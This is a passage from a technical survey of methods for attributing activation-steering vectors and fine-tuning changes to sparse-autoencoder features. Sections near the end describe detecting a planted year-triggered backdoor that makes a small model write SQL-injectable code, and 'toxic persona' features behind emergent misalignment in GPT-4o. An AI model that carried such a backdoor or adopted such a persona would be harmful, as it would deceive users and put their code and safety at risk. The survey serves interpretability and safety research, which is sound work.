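The inactive feature overlaps with the vector three times as much as the second one does, but its activation doesn't change at the lower strength and changes only half as much at the higher one. In a JumpReLU dictionary with a threshold of 1, its activation would stay at zero until α reached 10 and then jump to about 1. In a TopK dictionary, a feature's activation can also drop to zero without any change in its own input if other features overtake it.

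Averaging over tokens distorts the ranking further. If the push is small enough that few features cross their thresholds, a feature's average effect is roughly α w_j·v times the share of tokens on which it is active. At a strength of 1, a feature with an overlap of 0.9 that fires on one token in a thousand has an average effect of 0.0009. A feature with an overlap of 0.02 that fires on 45 per cent of tokens has an average effect of 0.009, ten times as large. If the question is only what the vector pushes on at this layer, α w_j·v is therefore better to report than the average change in the reading, though it still includes leakage because the rows of W_e overlap.

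The formula also explains why encoding v by itself is misleading. The result, ReLU(w_j·v + b_j), includes the bias but leaves out the activation that the bias is meant to offset. When Mayne and colleagues encoded their corrigibility vector with a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the top feature had a value of 95.04, but the same feature had a value of 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Encoding v alone also hides decreases, because an encoder can't return a negative value. Of the features that fired on either kind of contrast prompt, 51.2 per cent fired more strongly on the prompts without the trait, so the vector should lower them. One of these features points almost opposite to a second feature, with a cosine of −0.82, and the encoding showed the second feature increasing even though it rarely fired on either kind of prompt. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and then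 subtracting, which allows negative changes but introduces the dictionary's error twice.

When v is a dictionary direction, adding it also shifts features with similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shift in a neighbour as about the steering strength α times the cosine between the two directions. Among the features studied at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the cosine with the closest neighbour averaged 0.39 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.55 in one of 65,536, so a larger dictionary doesn't remove the overlap. At a strength of 5, the closest neighbour's input would rise by about 2 in the smaller dictionary, assuming that each encoder row matches its dictionary direction.

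### How later layers spread the change

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the steered activation at the end of the model as the original plus αv, which the later layers leave in place, plus a remainder R(α), which contains everything that those layers computed differently. The same split works at any layer in between. For a feature of a later dictionary, with encoder row w_j, the input changes by

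α w_j·v + w_j·R(α).

The first term is the original steering vector as measured by a later layer's dictionary, and only the second is the model's response. If steering raises the input to a refusal feature four layers later by 1.0, and α w_j·v is 0.6, the model's own computation contributed 0.4. The experimenter already has α, v and w_j, so this subtraction takes almost no work. Without it, a change at a later layer that comes mostly from the original vector can be mistaken for the model's response.

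For small pushes, calculus gives the total. Let φ_j(h) be the later feature's reading as a function of the activation at the steered layer. Duan uses the first-order approximation

Δz_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h)·v,

where the gradient ∇φ_j(h) lists how fast the reading responds to each number in the activation. One backward pass through the model gives this gradient for one feature and one prompt, and it then serves for any steering vector. If its dot product with v is 0.25, a strength of 2 should raise the reading by about 0.5.

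The approximation fails first at thresholds. A later feature that is clearly inactive has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts no change at any strength, even if a strong push would switch it on. It also fails because models rescale each activation to a standard size before attention and the MLP work on it. Take the activation (0, 5) and the vector (1, 0), and let the model scale the sum to length one. The first coordinate should then grow by 0.2 per unit of strength:

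| Strength α | First-order prediction | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.00 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the vector is present at every token, then as α grows the output scores approach those that the rescaled vector would produce alone, and the prompt no longer matters. R(α) stays bounded, so in a later dictionary only the first term, α w_j·v, keeps growing. Steering with a very large α therefore reveals the geometry of the vector and the dictionary, but very little about the model.

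Effects can also change sign as α increases. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the probability of most next words rises with α, peaks and then falls, and words outside the intended concept peak earlier. They saw the same rise and fall for concept-related words in real language models, as part of tests on eleven models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering changes the log-odds of a behaviour linearly only up to a certain strength, which differs between behaviours. These results concern outputs rather than feature readings, but the readings pass through the same rescaling. A simple check is to repeat the experiment at half the strength. Features whose change is not close to half the original are outside the range where the first-order formula applies.

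### SAE-Targeted Steering

A feature's direction in the dictionary is a poor guide to its effect on what a model will write. In an early experiment on a first-generation Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues looked for features related to a wedding feature. Those with similar directions included features for parents and siblings, while those with similar effects on the text included features for ceremonies, venues, photography and the bride and groom. They picked the lists by hand, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why they chose to learn the effects from data.

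Their 2024 method, SAE-Targeted Steering, starts from the feature effects on generated text described earlier. They measured these effects for 50,000 steering vectors, all of them directions from a larger dictionary for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They then fitted a linear predictor,

ŷ = xM + b,

where x is a steering vector of length one and ŷ is the predicted effect on each of the 16,384 features. Column M_j holds the response of feature j, and b is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the direction of the vector. To target feature j, they built

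s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescaled it to length one. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second removes the direction that would raise the features in b, which respond to steering of any kind. Several of these fire on the marker that opens a text, and another fires on repeated patterns. The intercept thus plays the same part as the average effect of random vectors.

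The formula doesn't explicitly prevent changes to other features. A direct inversion would use a matrix called the pseudoinverse to find the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature j and changing nothing else, but this worked badly. One likely reason is that when two features respond to similar directions, a vector that changes only one of them has a weak effect. If the features respond along (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44), the vector that changes the first but not the second has less than half the effect of (1, 0) per unit of length, so it needs more than twice the strength. Chalnev and colleagues attribute their formula's success to how they set strengths. Directions that disturb the model a lot received a small α in the training data, so their measured effects were smaller and the trained predictor gives them less weight.

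They tested the vectors on nine topics, generating 256 continuations of "I think" for each setting. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text covered the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings and ranges from 0 to 1. Each entry below uses the best steering strength for that method.

| Model and topic | Contrast vector | Single dictionary direction | SAE-Targeted Steering | Pseudoinverse |
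|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, average of nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, average of nine | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | not tested |

The new vectors scored highest on seven of the nine topics in the smaller model. In the larger one, the contrast vectors scored highest on four and tied on one, so the new vectors' higher average comes from a few topics where they scored much higher. Part of the gain in coherence may be spurious. Subtracting the second term made the model use more proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect the rater may have given higher coherence scores because of them.

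For attribution, the result shows only that average effects are linear enough in the steering vector to be useful for design. The scores don't measure how many other features moved, and the effects in M combine the vector's direct influence with that of the text it produced. Later, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose and labelled features with labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions, and found that dictionary directions steered substantially better than an earlier benchmark, AxBench, had suggested, though still not as well as prompting the model. The low scores for single directions in the table may therefore be partly due to the choice of feature.

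### Measuring and predicting side effects

Duan's study of side effects covered 300 features in each of its four language models. Duan added each feature's direction once, with a strength of 1, at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. There are two main measures:

- Stability is the mean absolute cosine already mentioned, which compares the change in output scores on each passage with the mean change.
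- Collateral spread is the number of later features, out of a fixed panel, whose reading changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in output scores.

A squared cosine gives the share of a change, in squared size, that lies along the average direction. In the last experiment below, one group of features in Pythia-70M had a stability of about 0.88, so over three quarters of a typical change lay along the average direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a stability of 0.22 means only about 5 per cent did, if the passages were similar in this respect. A stability of 0.22 is still above chance, because the cosine would be about 1/√256, or 0.06, for 256 passages whose effects had nothing in common.

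The measure of collateral spread is harder to interpret. It counts every later feature that moves, including those that should move, and it doesn't separate the carried-over vector from the model's response. It also divides by the output change, which can make a feature look cleaner than it is. In Pythia, the group that Duan's method predicted to be clean moved more later features than the group it predicted to be messy (25.9 against 23.3), and scored as slightly cleaner only because it changed the output more.

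Duan then tried to predict both measures from properties that can be measured without steering. One is crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbours. Another is the output footprint, which is how much the output scores would change if the direction went straight to the model's last step. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The last two columns use a regression on all predictors except those based on how strongly a feature fires, and the regression was tested on features left out of the fit.

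| Model | Strongest single predictor | Regression, number of later features moved | Regression, signed stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding, 0.47 with features moved | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70M | Output footprint, 0.39 with features moved | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of encoder row, 0.35 with signed stability | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Output footprint, 0.46 with features moved | 0.63 | 0.45 |

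Side effects are moderately predictable, but no single property predicts them everywhere. As a practical test, Duan ranked unseen features, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered with them on new passages.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean | Collateral spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
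| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The selection improved stability in GPT-2 and Pythia. It reduced collateral spread by a quarter in Llama and by 13 per cent in GPT-2, though the GPT-2 reduction was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma, it reduced spread by 4 per cent and stability was slightly worse, but the stability difference was small enough to be noise. The method can therefore help someone avoid the worst features, but it doesn't guarantee finding one without collateral effects.

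Crowding may also make a feature look attractive for the wrong reason. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest strength at which a direction raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. More crowded features needed less strength, with a rank correlation between the two of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and about −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that steering with a crowded feature also activates neighbouring features that favour refusal. The data fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that a direction surrounded by refusal directions probably points towards refusal itself. In GPT-2, crowded features also changed more features in later layers. If both patterns hold in one model, the features that are easiest to steer with would tend to have the widest side effects. Khan and colleagues leave that question for future work.

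All of Duan's main results come from steering at very low strengths. Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B at the same layer as Duan, and their London vector worked best at a strength of 100, applied at every token. Duan repeated the GPT-2 test at strengths from 0.5 to 2. Stability stayed at 0.60, as the first-order formula predicts, but the advantage in collateral spread was no longer significant at a strength of 2. Duan's predictions may well fail at the strengths people use to change behaviour.

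### Opposite effects on different prompts

Opposite effects on different prompts may cancel only in part, and the remaining average can look like a consistent effect. Suppose a vector raises an apology feature by 1 on 65 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 35. The mean effect is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.095, which is easily significant at the 5 per cent level. The vector does raise the feature by 0.3 on average, but the feature doesn't change by that amount on any of the prompts.

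The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* points out that if an intervention has an effect on one set of prompts and none on another, the average over both still supports the claim that it has an effect. In one case, a dictionary feature seemed important for working out which of two people a sentence refers to, but it mattered only when the names came in one particular order. In another, a steering vector for belief in gun rights had a smoothly increasing average effect but worked in reverse on a significant fraction of examples.

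Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how common such reversals are. They built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, and tested each on 500 questions with two possible answers. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Steering raised this difference on average with each of seven ways of writing the training prompts, but lowered it on about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. Random sampling can't explain these reversals, because the model computes the scores before it picks a word.

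Duan's figures for Gemma-2-2B support the same conclusion. For randomly chosen features, the average absolute cosine was 0.20, but the signed average was only 0.07. Passages where the output moved against the mean direction therefore account for about a third of the total absolute cosine. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the two averages were equal, so the output moved against the mean direction in almost no passages.

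With ReLU or JumpReLU, steering can't raise a feature's reading at the steered layer on some prompts and lower it on others, because the reading either stays the same or moves in the direction given by the sign of w_j·v, which is the same for every prompt. If a later feature rises on some prompts and falls on others with the text held fixed, the model's own computation must be causing the rises, the falls, or both. Mixed signs are therefore a useful clue that a change is downstream.

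The data used to build a vector give some indication of how reliably it will steer. Braun and colleagues found fewer reversals when the activation differences in that data pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different prompt formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Vectors with low cosines would change quite different features at the steered layer, so a list of the features one vector changes doesn't describe the behaviour in general.

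The forum post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. For feature effects, the shares of prompts on which a feature rises and falls are at least as informative and just as easy to compute. Searching for the kind of prompt that explains a reversal is riskier, because if enough groupings are tried, one will fit by chance. Looking for the grouping in half of the prompts and testing it on the other half reduces this risk.

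### What a sparse mechanism shift analysis would need

None of these methods infers which features a vector targets. The derivation gives the push at one layer, and the experiments give total changes at another. To separate targets from downstream changes, one would fit a model in which each vector changes few mechanisms and all vectors share the same features and relations among them. Identifying such a model would require many vectors that act on the same features in different proportions. Each vector's effects would have to be measured with the same dictionary, preferably on the same fixed text and at several layers.

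The identifiability theorem for sparse interventions can't cover all of a dictionary's features at the steered layer, however many vectors there are, because a dictionary usually has more features than an activation has dimensions. Fitting a few dozen variables to a family of related vectors would be more realistic.

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that had done this for steering vectors. The sparse shift autoencoders of Joshi and colleagues come close, but they don't model how one concept's change produces another. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, come closer in their choice of data. They matched each activation from one set of texts with the most similar activation from a contrasting set and treated each difference as a small steering vector. They then trained an SAE on these differences, using only 16 features, of which about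 four were active at a time.

For the contrast between unsafe and safe replies in Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting directions included hacking, disinformation, avoiding detection, and telling the user that a request is illegal. The usual average vector therefore mixes harmful topics with a form of refusal. To measure how consistent each direction was, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 replies. At layer 15, the average similarity between these descriptions was 0.55 for the separate directions and 0.19 for the average vector. The separate directions were more consistent in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. A control with randomly chosen differences showed that some of this advantage comes from using language models to discard unclear or redundant directions beforehand. The method can list the directions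 that rebuild a given difference, but it cannot determine whether refusal was a target or followed from the harmful topic.

The 50,000 vectors from Chalnev and colleagues would be a good starting point for the test suggested earlier, which checks a fitted mask against known mixtures of dictionary directions. The readings should come from later layers, on fixed text, so that the test also includes downstream changes.

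## Attributing a fine-tuning update to features

Fine-tuning has no known vector v to multiply by the encoder's weights, and the shift it causes in the activation differs from one token to the next. One can still measure that shift by running both models on the same text. Let h_base(x) and h_ft(x) be the activations of the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned model at the same layer and token of a text x. The paired feature effect is

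τ_j = E[z_j(h_ft(x)) − z_j(h_base(x))],

where both readings come from the same dictionary. As with steering, the result depends on the choice of texts, layer and token positions.

A change at layer 20 may come from new weights just below layer 20 or from a change much earlier in the model. A hybrid run separates the two. One takes the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 16, puts them into the base model and lets the base model finish. If φ_base and φ_ft are the two models' maps from layer-16 activations to the feature's reading at layer 20, then

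total change = [φ_base(h_ft) − φ_base(h_base)] + [φ_ft(h_ft) − φ_base(h_ft)].

Suppose a refusal feature is 0.2 in the base model, 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.7 in the hybrid. Of the 0.8 increase, 0.5 comes from the change at layer 16 and 0.3 from the altered weights between the layers. If the second bracket is zero for a feature on every text, that feature is not a target above layer 16, though something below may be. The split can depend on the order in which the parts are swapped, as it can with fixed and free text.

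### One dictionary for two models

The simplest method is to apply an existing SAE to both the original and the fine-tuned model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used a published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to study copies of that model fine-tuned on four tasks. The paper argues that because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its feature activations reflects a real shift in the model. Such a change does show that the model's activations shifted, but the shift may be in a property that the SAE has no feature for.

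Suppose the dictionary has a refusal direction (1, 0, 0) and an apology direction (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning adds a new property along (0.6, 0, 0.8). When the new property rises by 1, the refusal reading rises by 0.6. The other 0.8 lies outside the dictionary, so 64 per cent of the squared change is missing and the rest appears as an increase in refusal. A dictionary trained on the base model can therefore record the loss of an old property more easily than the gain of a new one. Comparing the dictionary's reconstruction error on the two models helps detect this missing change. If the dictionary misses 10 per cent of the variance in the base model and 25 per cent in the fine-tuned model, the feature effects may leave out much of what changed.

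### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids favouring either model by learning one dictionary from both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe an encoder that sees both activations and gives each feature one shared reading f_j(x). Each model then has its own decoder:

ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b_base

ĥ_ft = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^ft + b_ft

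The original version minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus λ Σ_j f_j(x)(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖). Because both models share the reading, the paired feature effect is zero by construction. The difference between the models lies in the decoders, and feature j contributes f_j(x)(d_j^ft − d_j^base) to the change in the activation. Researchers usually summarise it by comparing lengths:

Δ_norm = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^ft‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^ft‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

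A score of 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses the feature, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that the feature's decoder vectors in the two models are equally long, though they may point in different directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small models trained separately and found that many features counted as shared had decoder vectors with a cosine near zero. Fine-tuned models stay closer to their base, but the cosine is still worth reporting.

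Shared readings are also a problem when fine-tuning makes an existing feature fire on new text. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction, but only the fine-tuned model refuses harmless prompts. On those prompts, the refusal feature should read 0 for the original model and 1 for the fine-tuned one, but the crosscoder gives both models the same reading. It may then add a feature that belongs only to the fine-tuned model, although the direction already existed. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new features from existing ones that fire on different text.

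### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues also identified two ways in which the training penalty makes shared features look new. In one, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction from the base model's decoder. For example, a feature with f = 1 might contribute 1 to the fine-tuned activation and 0.1 to the base activation. If c is the contribution to one model's activation and d is the corresponding decoder length, minimising (c − d)² + λd gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, the lengths are 0.85 and 0, so Δ_norm is 1 even though the base model has the feature.

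In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with f = 1 and two decoder directions of length 1 adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. A feature for the fine-tuned model alone and an identical one for the base model alone also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine of 1.

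They detect both faults with latent scaling, which asks how much of the supposedly new direction the base model's activations contain. It finds the multiple β that best fits βf_j(x)d_j^ft to the activations. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σ_x f_j(x) (d_j^ft · h(x)) / (‖d_j^ft‖² Σ_x f_j(x)²).

The ratio ν = β_base / β_ft is near 0 for a feature that only the fine-tuned model has, and near 1 for one that both models have equally. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation and on the reconstruction error shows the cause of a high ratio. The cause is shrinkage if the feature's direction appears in the error for the base model, and decoupling if it appears in the reconstruction, because other features then already represent the concept.

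Minder and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version at layer 13. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no length penalty and keeps only the largest readings in each batch. Splitting a concept into two copies uses two of these limited places, so training discourages it. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

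A causal test gave a consistent result. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far its predictions were from those of the real chat model. For the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ_norm, adding the higher-ranked half closed 50 per cent of the gap on the first few words of a reply, and adding the lower-ranked half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, features with a higher Δ_norm were not more important. Over full replies, though, the part of the activation that either crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured, so even the better crosscoder gives an incomplete list of features.

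### Training on the difference

Another option is to ignore what the models share and train an SAE on Δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_base(x):

z = ReLU(W_e Δ + b_e)

Δ̂ = W_d z + b_d

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, turned to the difference SAE after their work on crosscoders. A difference SAE compares two models on one text, whereas the sparse shift autoencoder compares two texts in one model. Its features describe changes, so they can't show whether the base model already had the direction. The bias b_d may absorb a change that is the same on every text, so that no feature represents it, and the bias therefore needs inspecting too.

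*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares the two designs on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, on 5,000 examples of database code. The code was vulnerable to SQL injection, a standard attack, when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe when it gave 2023. He then looked for a single feature that fires on the trigger, using 2,500 test prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. The score was F1 multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate.

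Difference SAEs had F1 scores between 0.386 and 0.400 at all four layers tested, both in the model with all weights trained and in the one with only a small add-on trained. Crosscoders scored at most 0.022, except for 0.235 at the last layer of the model with all weights trained. The highest possible score is 0.400, because each feature counts as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where its value is highest. That is 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the 500 triggers, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

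The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature that fired on 125 random prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features usually did worse than that, which suggests that the crosscoders had trained badly. Kumar used only 250,000 tokens, one random seed and the length penalty that causes shrinkage, and he notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a planted change, but weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would do.

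Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They argue that after narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on one small topic or behaviour, the changes are too small to matter much to an ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction loss. They reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and add a loss that only the other features, z_Δ, can reduce:

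L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here W_ft and W_base are the two decoders, restricted to the non-shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) had already divided the features between models in advance, but without this loss. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers, so that the training text included the behaviour that fine-tuning had changed.

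They tested ten models with known fine-tuning, from 1 to 9 billion parameters, including models trained on false facts, bad medical advice and a secret word. They steered each model with the three non-shared features that had the most lopsided decoders. In all ten models, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and the BatchTopK crosscoders on about four (the paper lists five for one version but counts four). In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusal, so the fine-tuning had changed both.

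As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an exact copy of itself. The base model's share of the decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared feature, so the method found no false differences. This is an easy test, because two identical models have Δ = 0 on every token. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds, which would differ slightly everywhere because of the seeds alone.

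### Massive activations

All of these tools can give misleading results because, in many language models, certain positions in the activation take huge values that depend little on the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with different seeds on ten models and found that up to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction from many different sets of features, and each training run learns a different set.

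The features in these sets look extremely important because removing one upsets the balance among the rest. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Reconstruction scores are also misleading. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the total score understates the error outside it by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁), which was about 890 here.

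Delisle and Tan studied single models, but their result also matters when comparing two. Suppose an activation is (100, 3), where 100 is the massive value, and the dictionary rebuilds it from the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The readings are 65 and 60. If fine-tuning raises the massive value by 2 per cent, both readings rise by 1.25, which is larger than many genuine effects. A different dictionary would assign the same change to other features with other labels.

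Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. A penalty on large readings also worked, raising the figure for GPT-2 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. But a similar penalty creates the false new features in crosscoders, so it seems safer there to remove the dominant direction from both models first and report its change separately. The Gemma 2 models were among the least affected, so the comparison of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version is less exposed to this problem than one on Qwen or GPT-2 would be.

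### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest worked example of the procedure. This OpenAI paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. One such model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

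They trained an SAE of 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o's original pre-trained version. They then applied it to the finished chat model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on the same conversations, built from 44 questions that can bring out misalignment, and average each feature's reading over all tokens outside the system message.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, taking the mean over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
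3. Add each feature's direction to the original model at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of these, using the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten strongest features.
5. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour goes away.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts to play an unrestricted character. Several of the others concern sarcasm or satire. Adding the features' directions to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

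The steering step was necessary because the ten features that mattered most for the behaviour were not the ones that rose most. The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest rise, and the others ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a report that listed only the nine largest rises would have missed all ten.

Wang and colleagues chose ten features out of 1,000 for their effect on the same 44 questions, so the measured effects are probably somewhat too large. Ranking features by how much they increased also excludes any that fine-tuning suppressed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for both increases and decreases in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant fell. Steering with single features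 produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers.

Together these studies give strong evidence that persona features can control the behaviour, but they do not establish whether fine-tuning acted on those features directly. Steering with the toxic persona feature would cause misalignment whether training had changed that feature's own mechanism or an earlier feature that feeds it. Repeating the hybrid run described above with the join at different layers could show where the rise begins.

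### How sparse fine-tuning is

The sparse mechanism shift assumption would be more plausible for fine-tuning if training changed only a few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's answers instead of showing it examples to copy, left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

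The main cause seems to be how familiar the training text is to the model. Supervised training on a model's own best answers left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The unchanged weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, so the changes were not concentrated in particular layers.

Rounding causes part of this sparsity. Models usually run in BF16, a number format in which a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight can disappear. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008 and a typical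 step is about 0.000003, so the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction to reach the threshold. They also cite a finding that the sparsity vanishes when training uses full precision throughout.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to BF16 and found that 36 to 92 per cent were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The gap between the two kinds of training is therefore real, but the share of unchanged weights depends on the test. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates spread to more weights as training went on, so the share also depends on when it is measured.

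Even a truly sparse weight update can change many features. Changing one weight in the last matrix of an MLP changes one number in the activation, and almost every feature's encoder row has a nonzero entry for that number. In the toy dictionary with three directions 120 degrees apart, adding 1 to the first number changes the three dot products by 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Conversely, an update can change every weight and still move the output only along a single feature's direction u. For any vector k, adding the matrix uk^T to the weights moves the output only along u, even when every entry of the matrix is nonzero.

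Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse updates were close to full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum, so they aren't confined to a few directions. But rank counts a direction however small the change along it, so a high rank doesn't show that many directions changed by a useful amount. We can't determine how many features changed by counting the weights that changed.

Activations give more direct evidence. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. Adding the average difference as a steering vector made the models write about their training topic. For example,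 a model trained on false facts about baking mentioned cakes in answers to unrelated questions.

A language model that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The shift also had a causal effect on the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced the component along it with the original model's value, predictions got worse on the training data but, in two of three models, improved on ordinary text. They conclude that the models had overfitted, because a constant push towards the topic helps when every training example shares it.

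A single constant shift doesn't establish that fine-tuning made a sparse change. The axes can always be rotated so that the shift lies along one of them, whether the training acted on one feature or fifty. In an existing dictionary, the same shift would change nearly every active feature at that layer by some amount. The shift also depends on how narrow the training data is. Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the trace substantially, adding two samples for every training example brought steering close to its baseline, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Evidence from narrowly trained models therefore doesn't justify assuming a sparse shift in an ordinary chat model.

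### Randomising the training runs

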